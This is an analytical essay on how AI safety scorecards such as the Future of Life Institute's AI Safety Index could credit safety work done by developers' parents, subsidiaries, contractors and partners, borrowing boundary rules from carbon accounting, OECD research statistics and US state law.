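# Scoring AI developers' safety work across subsidiaries, contractors and partners

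## What is an AI safety scorecard, and whose work could it count?

An AI safety scorecard is a published rating that grades, scores or ranks AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, on their safety practices. These practices range from testing a model for dangerous abilities before release to protecting employees who report problems. The publishers so far have mostly been non-profits and university researchers. For example, SaferAI, a research non-profit, ranks companies' written risk-management frameworks, and a Stanford centre has scored how much developers disclose about their models.

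A widely reported example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and has published the Index since 2024. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July and was still the newest on the Institute's home page in early December.

Journalists are the most visible users of the grades. The Future of Life Institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that covered earlier editions. Developers seem to read them too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, said its survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. Tegmark was describing his own organization's influence, but five of the nine rated companies did answer the survey. Axios also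 pointed out that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share the concern. Such a panel may well grade severely, but if it does so for every company, their ranking need not change.

### From evidence to grade

A scorecard's publisher has to choose what to look at, collect evidence on it, judge the evidence, and combine the judgements into a result.

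An indicator is one item that a scorecard assesses, such as external testing before release. The Index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a developer's preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, such as the technical reports that developers publish with new models, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and press investigations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai filled some of the gaps by answering a 35-question survey. The Institute cannot check what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

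Seven outside experts then read the evidence and used written standards to give each company a letter grade in each domain the experts were assigned. In existential safety, an A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, and an F means the company has no credible strategy. But the Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain and keeps the individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot work out how much any one piece of work, such as a test by an outside laboratory, contributed to a grade.

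The last step is arithmetic. Each letter has a number (4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, down to 0 for an F), a domain score is the mean of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the mean of the domain scores:

overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6

The six domains count equally but have different numbers of indicators, so the domain a piece of work is filed under affects how much it counts. If a reviewer weighted all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four in existential safety would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten in information sharing would make up 1/60.

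| Name in the Index | Score | Grade | Owner or legal form, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Public benefit corporation, publicly traded |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Google |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | For-profit company |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | For-profit company |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Alibaba Group |
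| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.65 | F | SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | For-profit company |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | For-profit company |

The Index's results table gives OpenAI a C for its score of 2.28, while the text beside it gives a C+. The C fits the other companies' grades better, because a C+ on this scale begins at 2.3. If all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in some domain and one of them changed a C to a B, the domain score would rise by 1/7 and the overall score by 1/42, to about 2.30, the threshold for a C+. One reviewer's decision about whether to credit OpenAI for someone else's work could therefore determine OpenAI's letter grade.

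### Five ways that outside work reaches a developer

The rated entity is the organisation named and graded on the scorecard. Its own staff do only part of the safety work in the Index's evidence. The rest comes through five routes, and the Institute's evidence sheets and survey answers include an example of each.

Some safety work comes from an affiliate, usually a parent or subsidiary, meaning a company that controls the rated entity, that the rated entity controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it. OpenAI, for example, has a non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. When the Future of Life Institute asked whether OpenAI had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) controllable and safe, the company's answer included the Foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", with at least the first $1 billion to follow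 within a year of March 2026. The committee that oversees safety across OpenAI is also a committee of the Foundation.

A part-owned company is one in which the developer holds a stake too small to give it control. Meta has such a stake in Scale AI, a data company that tested Meta's model Muse Spark for resistance to harmful requests.

A contractor is an outside firm or person that the developer pays to do specified work. Irregular, a security firm, tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In its survey answer, OpenAI names three testers with no financial ties to the company. Irregular is not among them, although OpenAI lists it as free of governance ties. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but some decline.

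Partners, such as universities, public institutes and other developers, work with a developer but are not its suppliers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 before release. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports no financial or governance ties to either body. It gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished design details.

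Finally, a developer can pay for work without directing it. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals.

These labels describe an organisation's relationship to a developer, not the kind of organisation it is. The UK AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's models and also created the fund that OpenAI pays into, so it has two roles in OpenAI's record. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, appears in the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

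Customers are arguably another group whose safety work a scorecard could count. Mistral, which received an F, objected partly to whose work the Institute counted. It told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download and modify, even though the businesses that use such models can build in the safety controls they need.

### The name on the scorecard

The choice of which entity to rate is more or less a formality for a company such as Mistral, but it matters for a laboratory inside a large group. The Institute grades Google DeepMind, which it describes in its evidence as part of Google. Its comparison of whistleblowing policies has a column headed "Google", and the evidence on how staff can raise concerns includes Google's code of conduct. The bug bounty in Google DeepMind's record, which pays outsiders who find faults, covers AI products across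 Google and its parent Alphabet. Google's conduct can also count against the laboratory. Reviewers contrasted the public statements of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's political behavior.

Meta, like Google, is a large technology group with an AI laboratory inside it, but the Institute grades Meta under the group's name. Reviewers counted a $375 million jury finding over children's safety against it. That finding would have been harder to count if the Institute had named only Meta's AI laboratory.

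"Alibaba Cloud" is a similar choice. The evidence on its whistleblowing rules is Alibaba Group's code of ethics, and the safety strategy that the Index credits to it spans the team behind the Qwen models and Alibaba's security team. The Decoder's *Alibaba consolidates AI efforts under new business unit led by CEO* reports that the group moved the Qwen research team in March 2026 into a unit called Alibaba Token Hub, led directly by the group's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Chen's *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (2026) reports that in June Alibaba brought key model-development teams, including one from its shopping business, together in another unit under Wu. A scorecard that named Alibaba Group would not have needed to change after either reorganization.

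xAI has moved faster still. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announced in February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, as Isidore reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies* (2026). Public records name SpaceX as the managing member of xAI's holding company, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO this year* (2026). The Institute noted the acquisition in its evidence and kept the old name. In the month the Index came out, xAI rebranded itself, a change that Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter was soon using the new name, in Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks's *AISN #77* (2026). The owner may change again: SpaceX and Tesla were in merger talks at the start of December, according to SatNews' *SpaceX and Tesla Advance All-Stock Merger Talks Amid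 AI and Chip Push* (2026).

One of the Index's indicators concerns military uses of AI, and SpaceX is itself a large defence contractor. A grade for SpaceX would have to cover any AI in its defence contracts, which a grade for xAI alone could leave out.

Ownership does not always show who is in charge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its shares began trading in November, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on the SpaceX and Tesla talks. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose five members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can select a growing part of the company's board and eventually the majority. A scoring rule based on shareholdings would miss the Trust, which a rule based on control would have to account for.

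### Three separate questions

Before crediting Meta with Scale AI's test of Muse Spark, a scorecard's publisher has to decide whether Scale AI's work belongs in Meta's score at all. That depends on the scorecard's boundary, which determines which organisations' work and harms count towards a rated entity's score.

How much credit Meta should get is a separate question that depends on the attribution rule, which sets how much credit each organisation receives for a piece of work. Full counting gives every participant in joint work the whole credit, while fractional counting divides one unit of credit among them.

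An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. A publisher also has to decide whether a company that Meta partly owns is independent enough to be one. The publisher can't settle this with a boundary or an attribution rule.

However, counting an affiliate's work as the developer's own can help on one indicator and hurt on another. The Index's indicator for testing before release credits work by independent, unaffiliated experts, while its indicator for technical safety research counts the company's own publications. If the boundary includes Scale AI, Meta could claim Scale AI's research as its own but could no longer count Scale AI as an outside tester.

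Double counting means crediting the same work more than once, either to several developers or under several indicators for one developer. OpenAI's $7.5 million appears in the Index's evidence under two indicators in the existential-safety domain, so readers of the grade may overestimate the work done unless the reviewers accounted for the repetition.

Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in what the score should measure. A developer that does this gets a better grade for an equally dangerous model, and anyone who relies on the grade, such as a regulator, customer or job applicant, will trust that developer more than the evidence warrants.

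## Should a developer be scored with its parent, subsidiaries and part-owned companies?

A scorecard's publisher can score only the AI unit, which for Google would mean Google DeepMind. It can also include everything under common control, counting parents, subsidiaries and sister companies in full. Or it can count a share of each company in proportion to ownership.

Carbon accounting is the closest comparison, because a company that reports its emissions must first decide which factories and subsidiaries to count. Its rules are for measuring tonnes of gas, and nobody seems to have tested them on AI safety work, but the same ownership calculations can be used for AI developers.

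### Three approaches from carbon accounting

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership between the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, writes emissions rules that thousands of organisations use. Its current Corporate Standard, from 2004, lets a company choose between three approaches, which the Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* defines.

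Under the equity-share approach, a company counts an operation's emissions in proportion to its economic interest, meaning its share of the operation's risks and rewards. This is normally the same as the percentage it legally owns. Where the two differ, the company uses its economic interest.

Under the financial control approach, a company counts all the emissions of an operation if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies for its own economic benefit, and none if it can't. A company can have financial control with less than half of the shares, for instance if it has the right to most of the operation's benefits. Partners who share financial control of a joint venture each count emissions in proportion to their equity share.

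Under operational control, a company counts all of an operation's emissions if it or a subsidiary has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies there. The company with this authority is nearly always the one that runs the site. It can have operational control even if it needs the other owners' consent for some decisions, such as large investments.

For an AI developer, whoever directs the laboratory's budget and policies would have financial control, and whoever can order more tests or hold back a model would have operational control. They will often be the same company. But when emissions are reported by operational control, a joint venture that sets its own operating policies is not reported by any of the partners who jointly control it. By the same rule, a joint safety laboratory that governed itself would not count toward any developer's score.

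### A worked example

Suppose a parent company owns 100% of its AI laboratory, A, 60% of company B and 49% of company C. A has 100 safety staff, B has 50 and C has 80. Assume for now that the parent controls B but not C.

| Company | Parent's stake | Safety staff | A alone | Control | Equity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 60% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 49% | 80 | 0 | 0 | 39.2 |
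| Total | | 230 | 100 | 150 | 169.2 |

The equity-share total comes from multiplying each company's staff by the parent's stake:

(1.00 × 100) + (0.60 × 50) + (0.49 × 80) = 169.2

Equity share gives a higher total than control here because the parent gains 39.2 people in C and loses only 20 in B, for the other owners' 40% stake. If C had 30 safety staff instead of 80, the equity-share total would be 144.7, below the control total.

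The figure of 150 depends on a judgement about who controls B and C. If many small shareholders hold the other 51% of C, the parent may well have financial control of C, and the total becomes 230. If a contract gives B's other owner full authority over how B operates, the total under operational control is only 100. So readers can't tell which companies are included if a publisher says only that it used a "control" boundary.

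Scoring by control can also make the total jump after a small change in ownership. Suppose that the parent does not control C at 49% but would at 51%. Buying another 2% of the shares would then raise the control total from 150 to 230, even if nobody hired any more safety researchers. The equity-share total would rise only from 169.2 to 170.8. The best argument for equity share is that a small change in ownership makes only a small change in the score.

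Equity share also avoids double counting if every owner uses it. If B's other owner is also a rated developer, equity share credits 30 of B's 50 staff to the parent and 20 to the other developer. Control credits all 50 to the parent. But if each developer could choose its own approach, the parent would choose control and the other developer would choose equity share, so the scorecard would count 70 staff at a company that has 50. A publisher therefore has to apply the same approach to every developer.

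Equity share is hard to apply to a safety scorecard because most of what the scorecard assesses can't be divided. A publisher can credit a parent with 60% of B's staff or research budget, but it's hard to say what 60% of a whistleblowing policy would be, or 49% of a decision to delay a model. Rivals also invest in each other. Google holds shares in Anthropic, so equity share would credit Google with part of the safety record of a company that outranks Google DeepMind on the Future of Life Institute's Index. To avoid counting that work twice, the publisher would have to deduct the same part from Anthropic's record, even though Anthropic's models would be no less safe.

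### What the carbon revision would change

Draft changes in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) would remove the equity share approach. Only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions to CDP, an environmental reporting organisation, used it in 2023, and the drafters expect figures to be easier to compare without it.

Financial control would become the recommended approach, with a simpler test that a company controls whatever it consolidates, or combines with its own business, in its financial statements. A parent would count all of B's emissions and should also state separately how much corresponds to its own 60% and how much to the other owners' 40%. Its 49% share of C would go into a separate category for investments. In the example, the parent's main figure would be 150 safety staff, with a note that it also holds a stake worth 39.2 staff in a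 company it doesn't control. That seems a sensible way to treat a part-owned company on a scorecard too, since readers would see the stake and the parent would earn no points for it.

The draft keeps operational control as an alternative. It also recommends using operational control as an addition when the financial figures leave out too much, with the extra emissions kept outside the main total. A company that departs from the recommendations would have to explain why. The draft recommends, but does not require, that the explanation compare what the company controls financially with what it controls operationally.

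These proposals are not final. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that at a working-group meeting in July 2026 the secretariat still recommended financial control, with operational control as an addition or alternative. One member preferred an earlier wording, under which a company would add operational control when financial control "fails" to represent its emissions fairly, because an auditor could check this more objectively. Later that month GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would combine its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. Public consultation, planned for mid-2026, moved to the second quarter of 2027, and GHG Protocol now expects to publish the final standard in the last quarter of 2028. Companies can continue to use equity share until then.

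The drafters kept a choice of approaches partly because the programmes that use their standard have different requirements. But a scorecard's publisher sets its own rules and can apply one boundary to all the companies it rates.

The publisher may not want to copy the accounting test, however. Outsiders can check a list of consolidated subsidiaries only if the company publishes its accounts, and the test would probably also miss Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. For safety work, a more useful test is operational control, meaning the authority to set the rules for testing and release. Who holds that authority is harder to verify from outside, so the publisher would need to list the organisations it has placed inside each developer's boundary and give its reasons.

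### "Affiliate" in California and New York law

Two US state laws already define which companies count as an AI developer's affiliates. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish information about catastrophic risks. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", either directly or through intermediaries. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

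New York's definition of a "person" includes individuals, so two companies controlled by the same owner would be affiliates even if neither held a share in the other. But neither law's definitions set a percentage that amounts to control, so a 49% stake might or might not be enough.

California uses the term "affiliate" only to determine a developer's size, and New York uses it for this too. Under both laws, a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue would therefore count as large if its affiliates brought in $600 million.

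California requires more of large developers. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. These duties fall on the developer. Under the law, a parent's safety work cannot substitute for the laboratory's, and affiliates receive no credit.

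New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers by their spending on computing, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million overall, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state adopted the revenue test later. Group revenue is a reasonable guide to what a developer can afford, and the stated aim of California's law is to cover "well-resourced" developers. Using group revenue also stops a rich group from escaping the extra duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

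A scorecard could borrow the law's wording, which is short and already familiar to the developers' lawyers, but it should not cite the law as a reason for grouping companies in a safety score. Even if a parent's money is available to its laboratory, a sister company's safety research may not make the laboratory's models any safer.

### The case for scoring the group

A laboratory inside a large company does not set its own budget, and it may not have the final say on a release. The Future of Life Institute tells Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, because it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. If Google's executives can overrule the laboratory, a grade covering only the laboratory's researchers and written policies would leave out the people with the final say.

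The same is true of lobbying. The Institute wants Google DeepMind to align its public-policy positions with its leaders' statements on safety. A laboratory cannot easily do that alone if its parent speaks to legislators for the whole group.

Group scoring also puts pressure on the parent, which controls the budget. If the parent refuses a laboratory's request for 50 more safety researchers, a grade in the parent's name embarrasses the people who refused rather than the people who asked. Scoring the whole group also makes it less useful to move risky work into a sister company to protect the laboratory's score.

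### The case against

Scoring a developer with its whole corporate group can give it credit for safety work at businesses that have little to do with its most powerful models. Alphabet, Google's parent, also owns the driverless-car company Waymo. Waymo's work on avoiding crashes is AI safety in the ordinary sense, but it does nothing to stop a Google chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. Counting this work would reward Google for its size, since a developer like Anthropic has no car company.

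Grouping companies can also dilute a good record. Suppose A has 1,000 employees, including 100 who work on safety, and B has 4,000, including 50 who work on safety. Adding B raises the number of safety staff from 100 to 150 but lowers their share of the workforce from 10% to 3%. This would raise the parent's score if it were based on the number of safety staff but lower it if it were based on their percentage, although nothing at either company had changed.

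Group scoring also weakens the incentive to improve. If a publisher averaged ten companies in a group equally, a 10-point improvement at the AI laboratory would raise the group's score by one point, so the laboratory's managers would have little reason to make the effort.

I don't think these objections are decisive, because they are mostly about irrelevant work, which a publisher can exclude without excluding the parent.

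Scorers could count work only if it reduces the risk from the models that the rated developer trains or releases. Google's bug bounty would count because it covers the company's AI products. Alibaba's security team would count to the extent that it protects the Qwen models. Waymo's crash research would not count. A parent's decisions about the laboratory's budget and releases would always count.

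With that restriction, scoring a developer together with the companies that control it or that it controls is probably better than scoring the AI unit alone. This includes the executives who can overrule a laboratory and excludes most of the credit a large group could take for other companies' work.

### Two ratings that show more than one level

A publisher can also score the unit and the group separately. Two ratings outside AI do this, in different ways.

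Ranking Digital Rights, a programme that rates technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression, has assessed telecoms companies at the level of the parent group, an operating company and that company's services. For Vodafone, it assessed both the group and Vodafone UK. On governance, it has averaged the parent's and the operating company's scores. If a parent earned 80 for its commitments and the operating company earned 40, the average would be 60. It helps to publish both scores as well, because the average alone would hide that the company that deals with customers had not adopted the parent's commitments.

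The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services rates each nursing home individually. Since 2023 it has also published performance data, including average star ratings, for "affiliated entities", which are groups of homes that share owners, officers or managers. A group's average does not change any home's own stars. A family can look up the home where a relative will live and then check whether the group's other homes are rated poorly.

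The nursing-home design looks easier to adapt. A scorecard could grade Google DeepMind and print a grade for Google beside it, without deciding how much weight each deserves. This would add little work for companies such as Mistral, where the two grades would be the same. But an AI laboratory is less separate from its parent than one nursing home is from another. Some evidence, such as a group-wide code of conduct, would count toward both grades, so readers should not add them together.

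### Credit and blame

A publisher should count harms and safety work across the same set of companies, whichever set it picks. Suppose A has 100 safety staff and has had one serious incident, while B has 50 and has had five. A scorecard should show either A's figures alone or the combined total of 150 staff and six incidents. A parent would prefer to show 150 staff and one incident, but that would count B's staff and leave out its incidents.

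Developers have a reason to push for a score that counts their affiliates' good work but not their harms. They supply much of the evidence for their own good work, and they will mention an affiliate's research more readily than its lawsuits. Most of the evidence about harm comes from courts and journalists, who use whatever company name appears in the case.

The AI Safety Index rates Google DeepMind but credits it with Google's bug bounty. Its Summer 2026 edition added an indicator, Major Safety Incidents & Response, which the Future of Life Institute describes as assessing how companies handle harms that their AI systems caused or allegedly caused. The Index's introduction names Google, along with OpenAI, among companies facing wrongful-death claims over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm. Since Google DeepMind gets credit for Google's bug bounty, it would be consistent to count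 harms from Google's own chatbots against it too.

It is harder to decide whether the lawsuits over Character.AI, a separate chatbot company, should count against Google DeepMind. Families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders in 2024 but did not own it. On a literal reading of the Institute's description, Character.AI's chatbot is not one of Google's AI systems, so the harm would not count against Google DeepMind. A control boundary would give the same answer, provided Google also received no credit for any safety measures Character.AI took.

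That does not answer the claims against Google, because the families argued that Google itself helped create the technology. A boundary between organisations determines whether one is responsible for the other's conduct, but a developer is still responsible for its own, such as supplying a model or computing power to a company with poor safeguards. A publisher could leave Character.AI's product out of Google's record and still assess what Google did. It should also distinguish allegations in a lawsuit from established facts.

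The relevance test must also apply equally to credit and blame. If Waymo's safety research doesn't raise Google's score, a Waymo crash shouldn't lower it. Reviewers counted a jury finding over children's safety against Meta, so they should also be willing to consider what Meta has done to protect children on its platforms. If that work is too remote from AI models to earn credit, the jury finding is probably too remote to count against the company.

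Part-owned companies need the same treatment. If a developer gets no credit for the work of a company it doesn't control, as with Meta and Scale AI, it should not be blamed for that company's failures either. Readers may still want to know about the developer's stake.

### Mergers and earlier scores

A merger can change a score even when nobody's behaviour has changed. Suppose a scorecard credited A with 100 safety staff last year, when D had 60. A's parent has since bought D and merged it into A. A has also hired five safety staff and D's team has shrunk to 50, so the scorecard now shows 155. That looks like a large improvement on the published 100, but it is five fewer than the two companies had between them last year.

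Carbon accounting deals with this by recalculating past emissions. The GHG Protocol requires a company that tracks its emissions against a base year to recalculate that year's figure after a merger, acquisition or sale that makes a significant difference. The same applies when the company outsources an activity or brings one in-house. Ordinary growth does not trigger a recalculation, because it changes the amount actually emitted. The company sets and discloses its own threshold for what is significant, although the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets rules for corporate climate targets, requires a threshold of 5% or less. Companies must recalculate whether the result is higher or lower than the earlier figure.

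When a deal closes in the middle of a year, the GHG Protocol's current rule is to recalculate the whole year, or to wait until the following year if the data are missing. When the Protocol's working group discussed the rule in March 2026, one argument was that recalculated data for part of a year add too little to justify the burden. One member thought a pro-rata figure might be more intuitive beside the company's financial results (GHG Protocol, 2026).

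Grades are harder to restate than tonnes. To produce last year's grade for a merged company, a publisher needs last year's evidence on both parts and reviewers who will judge it by last year's standards. With the AI Safety Index, nobody outside the Future of Life Institute could do the calculation, because the individual grades are confidential. It would be easier for the publisher to grade both the old entity and the new one in the first edition after a merger. Readers could then compare the old entity with its past grades and use the new one as the starting point for later editions.

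SpaceX bought xAI between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, and xAI's grade fell from a D to an F. The Institute continued to rate xAI rather than SpaceX, so the fall did not come from counting evidence about the rocket business. If a later edition rates SpaceX instead, the grade could change because it covers a larger company. Readers could not tell whether that was the reason unless the same edition also graded the AI business separately.

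Changes of method need the same care, and carbon accounting also requires restatement for significant ones. The Summer 2026 Index added two indicators, on incidents and military use, to its current harms domain, which now has nine. The Index's scale runs from 0 to 4.3, the value of an A+. If reviewers weighted the nine indicators equally, the two additions could move a company's overall score by up to 4.3 × (2/9) × (1/6), or about 0.16. That is roughly half the usual gap between adjacent letter grades, so it could change a company's grade with no change in its conduct.

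If a developer sells a business, past incidents should stay on the record of whoever controlled the business at the time. The buyer should answer for how it deals with the consequences, including any fault in the product that it leaves unrepaired. Carbon rules are a poor guide here. When a company sells a factory, it removes the factory's emissions from its base year, which makes sense for measuring a trend. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could clear a fatal incident from its record by selling the chatbot business involved.

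A publisher therefore needs to keep showing the original grades next to any restated ones. It also needs to know when ownership changes. New York's law may help a little, because it requires large developers to file a statement identifying their major owners and to renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. For a publicly traded one the threshold is 50%, which would miss most part-owners. The statement also covers only the developer's owners, so a publisher would still have to find the developer's subsidiaries and minority stakes.

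## When should work done by contractors count?

A boundary based on control excludes contractors, because a developer that hires a security firm, for example, does not own or run it, and the firm can do the same work for a rival. But developers buy a good deal of the work that safety scorecards grade, so a publisher needs a rule for counting contracted work.

### The work that developers buy

Data labelling is probably the least visible kind of contractor work. Workers write or grade answers to dangerous requests, and the developer uses their work to teach its model what to refuse. None of the AI Safety Index's indicators covers this labelling directly, so it affects a developer's grade mainly through the model's behaviour, for example its score on a Center for AI Safety benchmark that checks whether models refuse appropriately.

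Some developers have used outside organisations for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Gray Swan and FAR.AI searched GPT-5.5 for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects at once. Meta said Handshake AI worked on jailbreaks of Muse Spark. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons. They found the model good at pulling together published research and weak at anything that needed a new approach. The Index's evidence does not record whether these experts were employees or contractors, so a reviewer could not have treated the two differently.

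Other organisations build evaluations, which test what a model can do. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and a multiple-choice test from Gryphon Scientific on the practical knowledge needed at each stage of making a biological threat. Google DeepMind developed 50 hacking challenges with an outside party it does not name.

A builder can also supply the same test to several developers. SecureBio's virology questions appear in the Index's evidence for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A publisher can fairly credit all four with running the test, but can credit a developer with building it only if that developer paid for the work.

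Content moderation means reviewing what users post or generate to find harmful material to remove or accounts to block. The most detailed official reporting on contract moderators covers social media rather than AI models, because EU law requires such reporting for social media.

### Who pays, who performs and who decides

A contract can involve a payer who funds the work, a performer who does it, and a decision-maker who chooses what happens with the result.

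Google DeepMind says it pays the outside organisations that test its models, and names Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among those that tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it published only high-level summaries of their findings, and made the final decision about what those summaries included.

The roles were different in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it did not pay for the tests, although it gives outside testers free use of its models. OpenAI still had the final say over its system card, the technical report it published with the model.

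Choosing whether to fix a fault, delay the model or release it anyway matters more than choosing whether to publish. Meta found in testing that Muse Spark without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model. Deloitte, Faculty AI and others had helped with Meta's biosecurity work, including interpreting the results, but the release was Meta's decision.

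If a scorecard gives one mark for "external testing", a developer that pays for an excellent test and then ignores the results could get the same mark as one that delays a release to fix what the testers found.

### How research statistics avoid counting a contract twice

Government statisticians have dealt with a similar problem in measuring research spending. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research statistics, separates intramural research, which an organisation performs itself, from extramural research, which it funds others to perform. Extramural research is also intramural for the organisation that performs it, so a total that includes both counts the same work twice.

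Suppose a developer pays a contractor $10 million for safety research, and both report the full amount as research. Adding their reports gives $20 million, although only $10 million of work took place.

| Rule | Developer | Contractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the work | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Performer rule | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Funder rule | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

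Either rule corrects the total. The OECD strongly recommends using reports from the organisations that do the research, and countries base their national research totals on these reports where they can. The organisation doing the work knows whether the money was spent on research, who provided it, and what year the work was done. A developer that pays in December for tests to be run the following spring might report them a year early.

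Subcontracting adds to the double counting. If the contractor passes $4 million to a specialist laboratory and all three organisations report everything they handled, the total rises to $24 million. Under the performer rule, the contractor reports $6 million and the laboratory $4 million. Under the funder rule, the developer reports the full $10 million and the contractor reports nothing, because the money came from the developer.

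The performer and funder rules measure a developer's effort differently, which matters more for a scorecard than for a national total. Suppose developer X spends $30 million on its own safety researchers and $10 million on contractors, while developer Y spends $35 million on its own researchers. The performer rule counts the safety research done inside each company, so it puts Y ahead, by $35 million to $30 million. The funder rule counts the safety research each company pays for, so it puts X ahead, by $40 million to $35 million.

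National statisticians also survey the contractors, so work left out of the developer's figures appears in the contractor's. But a scorecard that rates nine developers has no row for SecureBio or Gray Swan, so a strict performer rule would leave out their work. A publisher that wants to measure spending should therefore use the funder rule and report internal and external spending separately. It would have to ask developers for this split, because large companies' accounts often combine the two.

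### Contractors who work like employees

The OECD counts outside workers' research as a developer's own if the developer manages the work. If a developer hires 20 researchers through an agency and they work on its projects under its managers, the developer counts the cost as spending on its own research. It lists these people separately from its employees, and the agency leaves them out of its research figures. If the developer instead orders a finished study from a consultancy, the consultancy counts the work as its own research.

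When a developer contracts out a task that it needs for its own project, the work generally counts as the developer's research. A separate project that the contractor runs without detailed instructions from the developer's project manager usually counts as the contractor's. The two can be hard to tell apart, according to the manual.

Applied to safety work, this test would probably treat labellers who follow a developer's detailed instructions as part of the developer's own effort. A firm that designs and runs its own hacking tests would be a separate performer. The OECD wrote the test for research statistics, and much labelling and moderation isn't research, so it isn't an established rule for safety work. It is still a better guide than which company employs the worker.

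### What companies disclose about outsourced staff

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to report on content moderation every six months. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the template for these reports. The template has separate lines for moderators the platform employs directly and those it contracts from outside, both in full-time equivalents, so two half-time moderators count as one.

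Under the template, moderators count as external only if they work for a company outside the platform's legal group. Read literally, the template has no line for moderators at a sister company, who are neither the platform's own employees nor outside its group. A scorecard that copied the template's lines for internal and external moderators would need a third for affiliates.

The template also sensibly avoids double-counting people with more than one skill. A moderator who speaks German, French and English counts once under each language but only once in the total.

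But a common template does not guarantee good figures. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the new format, which eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, about 1.65 times the country's residents, businesses and monthly foreign tourists combined. The paper's main analyses did not cover moderator numbers, but a publisher that asks AI developers for contractor headcounts should expect to check them.

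The AI Safety Index survey asks companies for the approximate number of technical staff, in full-time equivalents, on teams that focus mainly on safety research. Companies are asked to count each person only once, by primary team. Of the five companies that answered the survey, only Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety.

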